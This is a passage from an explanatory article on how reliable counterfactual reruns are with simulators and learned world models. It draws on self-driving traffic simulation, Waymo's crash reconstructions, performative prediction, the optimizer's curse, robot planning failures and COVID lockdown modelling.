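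Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, searched all the articles listed in a large citation index as citing Lucas's paper. They found almost no empirical evidence confirming his argument. As a counterexample, they tested whether a fitted relation for the demand for money in the United Kingdom had stayed the same when the process behind its inputs changed. They concluded that it had, and that many other studies had similar results.

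A relation's past stability is weaker evidence that it will survive a new policy if earlier policy changes had little effect. *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models* argues that this explains the stability of many models fitted to US data. Even in an economy where people look ahead as Lucas described, the policy changes of recent decades would have altered the fitted relations too little for the usual tests to detect. The tests may also be flawed. *The Lucas critique and the stability of empirical models* (2009) uses simulated data to show that a change in the central bank's rule also changes the size of the model's random errors. Once the tests allow for this, they detect the instability that Lucas predicted.

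Many economists have since built models from people's decisions, but these models aren't guaranteed to be stable either. Hurtado, an economist at the Bank of Spain, found that the parameters of a standard model of this kind would have shifted markedly after the monetary shocks of the early 1970s.

Past stability is therefore most informative when the new rule resembles what people have already experienced. If the firm has sent between zero and five vans South each day and the times have always fitted 48 + 0.1n, it can predict the effect of a sixth van with some confidence, but the same data are little help in predicting the effect of a hundred.

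### Replaying recorded traffic

Other people on the road can respond to a car's changed plan within a second. Suppose engineers have a recording of a self-driving car's trip and want to know what would have happened if the car had braked earlier. The simplest method is log replay, in which every other vehicle follows its recorded path whatever the simulated car does. In the alternative, reactive simulation, a driver model controls each of the other vehicles. The AXIS system uses this method.

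Imagine that the car is travelling at 20 metres per second with another car 30 metres behind it at the same speed. In the rerun, it brakes at 4 metres per second squared, earlier than it really did. Under log replay, the car behind keeps its recorded speed and hits it after 3.9 seconds. If a simulated driver instead reacts after τ seconds and brakes equally hard, the gap when both cars have stopped is

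30 − 20τ metres.

If the car brakes early, a driver behind it who reacts in one second stops 10 metres short, but one who takes two seconds hits it. Log replay makes early braking look dangerous in both cases. A simulator that gives every driver fast reactions makes it look safe, even when the real driver was looking at his phone.

Replay can also hide collisions. If an oncoming driver swerved to avoid the car, he will swerve in every replay, so a rerun in which the car doesn't brake may look safe.

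Waymo, a company that runs self-driving taxis, combined the two methods in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020). After a safety driver had taken over, engineers simulated what the car would have done under the software's control and checked whether its path overlapped with the recorded position of any other road user. If necessary, they then simulated how the other road users would have responded. Engineers can identify a false collision with a car behind this way, but not a collision that replay misses, because the paths don't overlap.

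Some researchers still prefer replay for testing. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) uses reactive traffic to train a driving model but recorded traffic to test it, so that the score doesn't also depend on how well the simulator predicts other drivers. *DriveE2E* (2025) uses replay because it is realistic and repeatable, and warns that reactive models may be unstable or unrealistic. These are good reasons to use replay when comparing driving models under identical conditions, but replay can't tell an engineer how the driver behind would have responded to a changed plan.

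### How realistic are simulated drivers?

*ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests how simulated drivers cope when a self-driving car departs from the recording. It takes 2,636 scenes from nuPlan, a large set of recorded drives, and gives the car a different eight-second path in each, such as another turn or an unexpected stop. Under log replay, the car collided with another vehicle in 83.46% of scenes. Zhang and colleagues chose paths that would cause conflict, so this figure doesn't show how often replay fails in general.

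They then counted the vehicles that hit the self-driving car through their own fault. Replay produced 0.98 per scene, and six learned models of traffic produced between 0.14 and 0.62. When the three best models also controlled the self-driving car, the count fell to about 0.01. A model that controls every vehicle can coordinate them, but it can't coordinate them with a car whose next move is decided outside the model. A what-if rerun has the same difficulty, because the user decides what one of the cars does. Good scores for realism, which measure how closely simulated traffic matches recordings, therefore don't guarantee good reactions. One model matched the recordings more closely than its predecessor but reacted slightly worse.

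No recording shows how the real drivers would have responded to the new paths, so Zhang and colleagues measured collisions, driving off the road and similar faults. Simulated drivers who never crash get the best collision score on such a test, even though real drivers sometimes crash.

Records of real crashes can fill part of this gap. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) reports that real drivers brake harder as a collision approaches, while the simulated drivers in two earlier crash generators mostly keep accelerating. The paper's generator, CrashSim, reproduces the braking. If the other drivers in a rerun kept accelerating, the self-driving car would have to avoid the crash alone, and braking earlier could look less effective than it is.

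The choice of simulated drivers can even reverse a comparison between planners. The original nuPlan test uses a simple rule that adjusts each driver's speed to the vehicle ahead. In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) replaced these drivers with ones learned from recordings and retested several planners on a set of difficult scenes.

| What controlled the self-driving car | Score among rule-based drivers | Score among learned drivers |
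|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner | 75.19 | 67.33 |
| PlanTF, a planner that imitates human driving | 60.34 | 73.41 |
| The human driver's recorded path | 68.80 | 85.85 |

The last row supports Peng and colleagues' view that the learned drivers are more realistic, since a path that a person drove should fit into the traffic around it. PlanTF's gain is harder to interpret because the planner and the learned drivers both imitate recorded human driving, so they may interact better with each other than either would with real traffic. An engineer who gets the same answer with both kinds of driver has more reason to trust it, though both kinds could be wrong in the same way.

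### Waymo's reconstructions of fatal crashes

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), who all worked for Waymo, asked in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* how Waymo's software would have handled real crashes. They started with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. They dropped crashes with missing records, on roads the software could not use, or without a suitable vehicle to replace, which left 72. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the vehicles' movements from police reports and other evidence without knowing the purpose of the work.

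Scanlon and colleagues then replaced one human driver at a time with Waymo's software. They used "initiator" for the person who made the first unexpected move, such as running a red light, and "responder" for the person who had to react. They ran each case five times and reported the worst result.

| Driver replaced | Simulated cases | Crash avoided | Crash less severe | Crash unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
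| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

In 20 of the 32 crashes that the software avoided as responder, it didn't need to brake or steer hard. In the four less severe crashes, its speed at impact was 19% to 66% lower than the human driver's. In all three unchanged cases, another vehicle hit the car from behind.

The results for initiators depend little on how other people react, because the software avoided these crashes mainly by staying in its lane, stopping at red lights and waiting for a safe gap. But Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that rerunning crashes that humans started can't show which crashes the software itself might start.

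The results for responders depend more on the other driver. In the simulations, that driver makes no attempt to avoid the crash, even if the real one did. Scanlon and colleagues regard this as generally cautious, because drivers often brake or swerve before a collision. The assumption probably understates how many crashes would be avoided if both drivers reacted, although a driver who swerves may move into the other car's escape path. The reconstructions also leave out most of the surrounding traffic, so when the software brakes hard, there is usually no car behind that could run into it.

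Each run also depends on an assumption about timing. If the original responder was driving 20 mph over the limit, a Waymo car that kept to the limit would reach the junction later and might not meet the other vehicle. Scanlon and colleagues therefore adjusted its starting point so that the two would still collide if neither took evasive action. Their results show how the software would handle a similar conflict, but not whether that conflict would have happened with Waymo driving. They note that an initiator's decision to turn may have depended on the responder's speed. A driver who misjudged the gap in front of a speeding car might have crossed safely in front of a slower one.

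Waymo later also tested a model of a human driver in the responder crashes, except those in which the car was hit from behind. The human model drives exactly as Waymo's software does until the conflict begins, so any difference in outcome comes from how each reacts to the conflict, not from more careful driving beforehand.

Each of these simulations changes one driver in one crash. If self-driving cars filled a city, other people would have time to adapt to them. Scanlon and colleagues mention that human drivers might misread the cars' intentions or behave differently around them, which could cause kinds of crashes that aren't in the old records. Pedestrians who learned that the cars always stop might step into the road more often. The 82% of responder crashes avoided in the simulations is therefore not an estimate of the share a large fleet would prevent, and Scanlon and colleagues warn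 against treating their results as a full estimate of the effect on safety.

### When people respond to the forecast

People can also respond to the prediction itself. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that this influence can make the prediction false or come true.

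Suppose the firm's 100 drivers choose their own roads after seeing a forecast of f minutes for South, and 40 + 5(52 − f) of them go that way. A forecast of 48 minutes attracts 60 drivers, so the trip takes 54. If the firm then forecasts 54, only 30 drivers choose South and the trip takes 51. Repeating the correction gives trips of 52.5 and then 51.75 minutes, and the forecast settles at 52. Perdomo and colleagues call such a forecast performatively stable, because it matches the outcome when people act on it.

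Repeatedly correcting the forecast doesn't always lead to a stable one. If the drivers respond three times as strongly, all 100 take South when the forecast is 48 minutes, and the trip takes 58. When the forecast is corrected to 58, nobody takes South, the trip time falls back to 48, and the cycle repeats. Perdomo and colleagues work out the conditions under which retraining a model on the results of its own predictions reaches a stable point.

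The economist Oskar Morgenstern believed that any influential economic forecast would invalidate itself. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) recounts the reply that if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast, some forecast must equal the outcome it causes. In the example, that forecast is 52 minutes, even with the stronger response.

But an accurate forecast can be a poor one to publish. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that accurate predictions are always possible, however they influence events, but often undesirable. When the firm forecasts 52 minutes, 40 drivers go South and nobody saves any time. The fleet would save 40 minutes if only 20 went, but to attract exactly 20 the firm would have to forecast 56 minutes for a trip that would then take 50. If the firm itself assigned 20 vans to South, it could get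 the same saving without a false forecast.

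## Errors in the model and the planner's tendency to select them

Even if the firm's vans don't affect traffic and each van's road is chosen by coin flip, the firm's model contains only estimates of the two travel times. An error that affects both estimates equally doesn't distort a rerun's comparison of the roads. But errors often affect one action more than the other, because systems usually have less data on the actions they reject and planners tend to choose actions that the model overrates.

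### Few data and long rollouts

A firm that follows its planner's advice mostly collects data about that advice. Suppose it has records of 900 trips on North and 9 on South, and times on each road vary with a standard deviation of 12 minutes. The standard error of an average, which measures how far it typically is from the true value, is 12/√n. That gives 0.4 minutes for North and 4 minutes for South. The standard error of the contrast is

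√(0.4² + 4²) = 4.02 minutes,

so almost all the uncertainty comes from the foil. Another 900 trips on North would only reduce it to 4.01.

Rollouts can make a small error much larger, because the model uses each predicted state as the starting point for the next step. If every step adds a new error ε and multiplies the existing error by L, the total after k steps is

ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹) = ε(Lᵏ − 1)/(L − 1),

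or simply kε if L is 1. Suppose the model simulates the South road in 40 stretches of one kilometre and underestimates the time for each by 0.1 minutes, or six seconds.

| What happens to a delay in each later stretch | L | Error after 10 km | After 20 km | After 40 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The driver makes up a tenth of it | 0.9 | 0.7 minutes | 0.9 minutes | 1.0 minutes |
| It stays the same | 1 | 1.0 minutes | 2.0 minutes | 4.0 minutes |
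| It grows by a tenth, because a late van meets heavier traffic | 1.1 | 1.6 minutes | 5.7 minutes | 44.3 minutes |

The survey *World Models* lists compounding prediction errors among the field's persistent challenges. Shorter rollouts reduce the problem, but they can stop before the consequences of an action appear, as the ten-minute simulation of the South road did.

A system that acts on its plan can correct such errors by observing the real state and planning again. The rerun of the foil can't be corrected this way because nobody drives down the South road. An error in the tenth kilometre therefore affects the prediction for the remaining thirty.

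### When errors cancel

If the model leaves out the three minutes that drivers spend loading, both travel times are three minutes too low, but the difference between them is still right. *Counterfactual World Models* expresses this by writing the learned prediction as

μ̂(z, a) = μ(z, a) + e(z, a),

where μ is the true average outcome of action a in situation z, and e is the model's error. The error in the predicted contrast between A and B is then

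e_Δ = e(z, B) − e(z, A).

A model with large errors about both actions can still give the right contrast between them, but even small errors can make it get the sign wrong if the true difference is small.

For the paper's rule of adding the predicted contrast to the observed outcome, the average squared error in a single measured quantity is

Var(y(B) − y(A)) + e_Δ².

A more accurate model can reduce only the second term, and any error common to both predictions has dropped out of it.

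Errors are most likely to cancel when two plans have a lot in common. If both routes begin with the same ten kilometres, a mistake about that stretch affects both totals equally. An error from having only nine South trips affects only the South total, so it remains in the difference between the totals.

The formula takes the two actions as given. But the planner chose A because μ̂(z, A) looked good, and it may have looked good because the error e(z, A) was favourable.

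### The optimizer's curse

Suppose ten roads lead to the customer and all of them really take 50 minutes. The model's estimate for each road has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 minutes. Each estimate is right on average. But the planner recommends the road with the lowest estimate, and the lowest of ten such numbers is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean:

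50 − 1.54 × 5 = 42.3 minutes.

The ten estimates still average 50, so the nine rejected roads average (500 − 42.3)/9 = 50.9 minutes. If the dispatcher asks about one of these at random, the rerun will show an average saving of about 8.5 minutes (before rounding), although the real saving is zero. Even the second-ranked road will appear 2.7 minutes slower than the chosen one.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analyses this effect in business decisions, where analysts rank options by their estimated value. The effect grows with the number of options.

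| Roads compared | Average estimate for the chosen road | Apparent saving over the average rejected road |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47.2 minutes | 5.6 minutes |
| 3 | 45.8 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| 10 | 42.3 minutes | 8.5 minutes |
| 100 | 37.5 minutes | 12.7 minutes |

The overestimate shrinks when the options really differ. In Smith and Winkler's simulation with three options, the chosen option's estimate was too good by 0.85 standard deviations when all three were equally good. When their true values were two standard deviations apart, it was too good by 0.21, and the best option won 92% of the time. If three roads take 50, 60 and 70 minutes and the standard deviation is 5 minutes, the planner would usually choose the fastest road and underestimate its travel time by about a minute. These figures come from *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (2007). The original paper gave 0.05 instead of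 0.21 because of an error in the simulation model.

Shared errors also weaken the effect, because they move all the estimates together. If three quarters of the error variance is shared by all ten roads, the false saving falls from 8.5 to 4.3 minutes.

The false saving also depends on the type of rerun. If a simulator scores one fixed foil, only the recommended plan was selected for its estimate. Krarup and colleagues' system plans again under the user's constraint, so it also selects the best-looking plan that contains the foil, and that plan's estimate will be too good as well. Suppose each of two roads has ten plans, with the same true time and the same errors as before. The best plan overall appears to take 40.7 minutes and the best plan on the other road 43.9, so the false saving is only about 3.3 minutes.

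The planner can also recommend the plan with the largest error, even though the foil usually has less data. Estimates that are far too favorable are most common among options with little data, and a planner that compares thousands of plans has many chances to find one.

### A failed plan with a predicted cost of 2.87

*PhyLatent* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes such a failure in LeWorldModel, a learned world model that plans from images. A simulated robot arm has to move a cube to a goal position. The model turns each image into 192 numbers and predicts how they will change with the robot's actions. The planner judges each plan by the squared distance between the numbers predicted after 25 steps and the numbers for an image of the goal. It draws 300 candidate plans, keeps the 30 with the smallest predicted distances, draws new candidates similar to those, and continues for ten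 rounds.

Zeng and colleagues restored the simulator to the state where the planner had made its decision and carried out an alternative plan.

| | Predicted cost | Cost of the actual result | Did the robot succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's plan | 2.87 | 227.16 | No |
| Alternative | 55.00 | 81.32 | Yes, at step 22 |

A rerun in the model would have predicted that the alternative cost 52.13 more than the planner's plan, when it actually cost 145.84 less. The model underestimated the cost of the alternative by 26.32 and of the planner's plan by 224.29, so only 26.32 of the error cancelled when the two were compared.

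The alternative came from the fourth round of the planner's own search, so the planner had already evaluated it and gone on to other candidates. Zeng and colleagues chose the case from failed attempts to illustrate one type of failure, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen. They also point out that the planner builds its final plan from the whole group of best candidates rather than executing the single best one, so their replay doesn't reconstruct what it would otherwise have done. The replay also doesn't isolate a single cause inside the model, because they changed the actions and not the model. The numbers are consistent with the planner having selected a favourable error, but they don't prove that this selection produced them.

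A separate test indicates how common the model's errors are. Zeng and colleagues tried seven fixed actions from each of 900 starting states and checked whether the model predicted a larger difference between actions with very different results than between actions with similar ones. LeWorldModel got this order wrong in 14.47% of comparisons, counting only those where it ordered the actual results correctly. The researchers fixed the actions before testing the model, so this rate excludes any additional error from the planner's selection.

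The paper's own model, PhyLatent, lowered the rate to 7.65% and raised success at the cube task from 69.67% to 81.67%. Most of the improvement seems to come from training the model to recover physical measurements, such as the positions of the arm and the cube. Adding only this training to LeWorldModel gave 80.67% success. Removing the parts of PhyLatent's training meant to structure the predicted results of different actions left its success almost unchanged, at 81.17%.

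### Lockdown estimates from models that fit the same data

In the robot's case, carrying out both plans revealed the mistake. Sometimes several models fit all the available data and give different predictions only for options nobody tried, as happened with models of the effect of COVID-19 lockdowns.

In 2020, a team at Imperial College London fitted a model to deaths in 11 European countries and estimated what would have happened if transmission had not fallen. The university's article *Lockdown and school closures in Europe may have prevented 3.1m deaths* reports the team's conclusion that the measures saved about 3.1 million lives. The team estimated that lockdown alone reduced transmission by 81%, with an interval of 75–87%.

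The model is built around the reproduction number Rₜ, the average number of people whom each infected person infects at time t. New infections follow the equation

iₜ = Rₜ Σ iₛ gₜ₋ₛ,

where the sum runs over all earlier days s, and g gives the probability of each delay between one infection and the next. A similar sum converts infections into later deaths. In this model, Rₜ could change only when a government introduced a measure, and it changed at once. If people had already started staying at home, the model could only attribute the effect to a measure.

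Other researchers applied a second model, which the Imperial team had developed for US states, to the same countries. In that model, Rₜ follows data on people's movements. Both models matched the daily deaths closely, and the second did at least as well in 9 of the 11 countries. But in the second model, Rₜ in the United Kingdom had already fallen from 4.46 to 1.46 when lockdown began. Reaching 0.85 takes an 81% reduction from 4.46 but only a 42% reduction from 1.46. With the second model, the researchers found little or no benefit from lockdown. They concluded that the estimate depended heavily on the choice of model, not that lockdowns had no effect in reality.

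A model based on people's movements can fit better and still hide part of lockdown's effect, because lockdown keeps people at home. The Imperial team proposed a third model that included both movement data and lockdown, and found that lockdown still had a significant effect. When the critics added the other measures to that model, a ban on public events appeared about as effective as lockdown.

Another group reran the original code and looked at Sweden, which had no lockdown. The model allowed an extra effect in each country for the last measure introduced there. In Sweden, this was the ban on public events, which appeared to reduce transmission by 71%, compared with less than 2% in the other ten countries. When the group treated a different measure as the last one, that measure appeared to produce most of the reduction.

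Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020), from the Imperial team, responded in *Reply to: The effect of interventions on COVID-19*. Bhatt, Ferguson and colleagues (2022), writing at greater length in *Semi-Mechanistic Bayesian modeling of COVID-19 with Renewal Processes*, maintain that the later course of the epidemic bore out the approach, but accept that governments often introduced measures too close together to separate their effects easily, and that the data can't determine some of the model's numbers at all. For example, if researchers choose the wrong figure for the share of infected people who die, the same deaths may fit either the explanation that the measures worked or the explanation that the virus was running out of people to infect. Accurate forecasts with the measures in place don't test what the model predicts without a lockdown.

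### Shrinking the estimates

One remedy for the optimizer's curse is to adjust every estimate towards the average before comparing the options. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a blog post by an author of a similar paper from 2007, notes that both that paper and Smith and Winkler's use a form of Bayesian analysis for this problem. In a simple version, the true times of the roads vary around a mean m with standard deviation τ, and an estimate has an error with standard deviation σ. The best guess for the true time is then

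m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (estimate − m).

If the ten roads are equally fast, τ is 0 and every adjusted estimate is 50 minutes, so the false saving disappears. If the roads differ, with τ and σ both equal to 5, the adjustment reduces the average apparent saving from 12.1 minutes to 6.0, which is the true average saving.

The adjustment can also change the recommendation. Suppose m is 50 and τ is 5. A familiar road has an estimate of 44 minutes with σ = 1, and a rarely used one has an estimate of 41 with σ = 10. The adjusted times are 44.2 and 48.2 minutes, so the planner should recommend the familiar road.

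Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, tested a more elaborate version in simulations and at Meta. They report that it removed more bias than existing methods and gave more reliable intervals, even when the data departed substantially from its assumptions. Their method works on experiments with a treated group and a control group, where researchers can calculate σ from the data. It is much harder to know σ for a world model's prediction about an untried plan, and if the developers set it too low, the adjustment will be too small. Shrinking the estimates also doesn't remove confounding.

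### Ensembles and second models

Developers can roughly estimate σ by training several models on the same task, with different random starting points or different samples of the data, and comparing their predictions. Such a group of models is called an ensemble. If the predictions for South differ widely, the user knows that the data provide little information about that road.

Averaging the predictions also reduces the error, but only the part that the models don't share. If the errors of any two models for the same road have correlation ρ, the average of M models has an error with standard deviation

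σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M).

With five models, σ = 5 and unrelated errors, the standard deviation is 2.2 minutes, and the false saving among ten roads falls from 8.5 to 3.8 minutes. With ρ = 0.8, the standard deviation is 4.6 minutes and the false saving is still 7.8 minutes. Models trained on the same trips probably share much of their error. Every accurate fit to the dispatchers' logs would put South near 57.6 minutes, and a user could easily mistake this agreement for evidence about the road.

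A planner can also use the disagreement when it chooses a plan, for example by judging each plan on the worst prediction in the ensemble. It is then less likely to choose a plan because of one model's error, but it may reject good plans just because few people have tried them. The correct answer to "Why not South?" may then be that the firm knows too little about South, which a comparison of average minutes would not show.

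A second model can also check a contrast by scoring the chosen road and the foil after the first model's planner has made the choice. If its errors are unrelated to the first model's, the false saving of 8.5 minutes becomes zero on average, because the errors that determined the choice aren't in the second model. If the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.8, an average of 6.8 minutes of the false saving remains. The firm could make the errors more independent by fitting each model to a different half of its trips, though each model would then have less data.

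How many of one model's errors a second model can catch depends on how much their errors overlap. On the same robot comparisons, LeWorldModel was wrong 14.47% of the time and PhyLatent 7.65%. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in only 1.1% of comparisons. If PhyLatent failed only where LeWorldModel also failed, both would be wrong in 7.65%, and checking LeWorldModel's answers against PhyLatent's would miss about half of LeWorldModel's errors.

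The second lockdown model showed that the result depended on an assumption, but not which assumption was right. *Comparing modelling approaches for the estimation of government intervention effects in COVID-19* reports a similar disagreement between three methods applied to US data. Methods that didn't explicitly compare places with and without a measure tended to overestimate its effect, because people were changing their behaviour voluntarily at the same time. Understanding why methods disagree is a better way to choose between them than counting how many support each answer.

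### Reporting a range

A range would show the dispatcher that the saving is uncertain, but the usual calculation doesn't account for how the road was chosen. If the error has a standard deviation of 5 minutes, a 95% interval extends 9.8 minutes on either side of the estimate. This interval contains the true time in 95% of cases for a road picked in advance, but in only 78% (0.975¹⁰) for a road the planner picks from ten equally good ones, because the planner tends to pick the roads whose times the model has underestimated most.

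An interval from a single model also leaves out uncertainty about the model itself. The 75–87% interval for lockdown doesn't cover the much smaller effect in the second model. *Understanding the effectiveness of government interventions against the resurgence of COVID-19* examines this uncertainty by repeating its estimates under 86 conditions, varying the model's structure, the assumed delays and the regions in the data. Its main estimate for night-time curfews is a 13% reduction in transmission (interval 6–20%). The paper argues that estimates highly sensitive to such changes should not guide policy. It also notes that a curfew may do less where a government has already banned all gatherings, so a user can't apply the 13% to every foil that includes a curfew.

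Such a range covers only the assumptions that researchers thought to vary. *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK*, a review of pandemic research, found that many modelling studies did not even give numerical estimates with confidence intervals.

### Trying the foil

The firm can also send some vans down the rejected road. New data help most where data are scarce. Adding 27 trips to the 9 on South would halve the standard error for that road, from 4 minutes to 2. The firm should choose the mornings for these trips at random to avoid confounding. It should also compare the roads using new trips on both, because the recommended road may have been chosen because its old estimate was too favourable.

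A trial also needs a measurement that doesn't depend on the model. In another of Zeng and colleagues' cases, measuring the cube's position showed that the planner's plan left it 10.00 cm from the goal, while an alternative brought it within 1.49 cm, close enough to succeed. But when LeWorldModel processed images of the two actual results, it gave the failed plan the lower cost, 207.37 compared with 345.24, so using the model to score the trials would have confirmed the wrong choice.

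Zeng and colleagues could also return their simulator to exactly the same state, which is rarely possible in the real world. Some decisions can't even be tested in a randomised trial. *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 transmission*, a review of evidence from four countries, points out that researchers can't randomly assign individuals to most pandemic measures other than masks. Governments also introduced measures in response to case numbers, which confounds comparisons between places with and without a lockdown.
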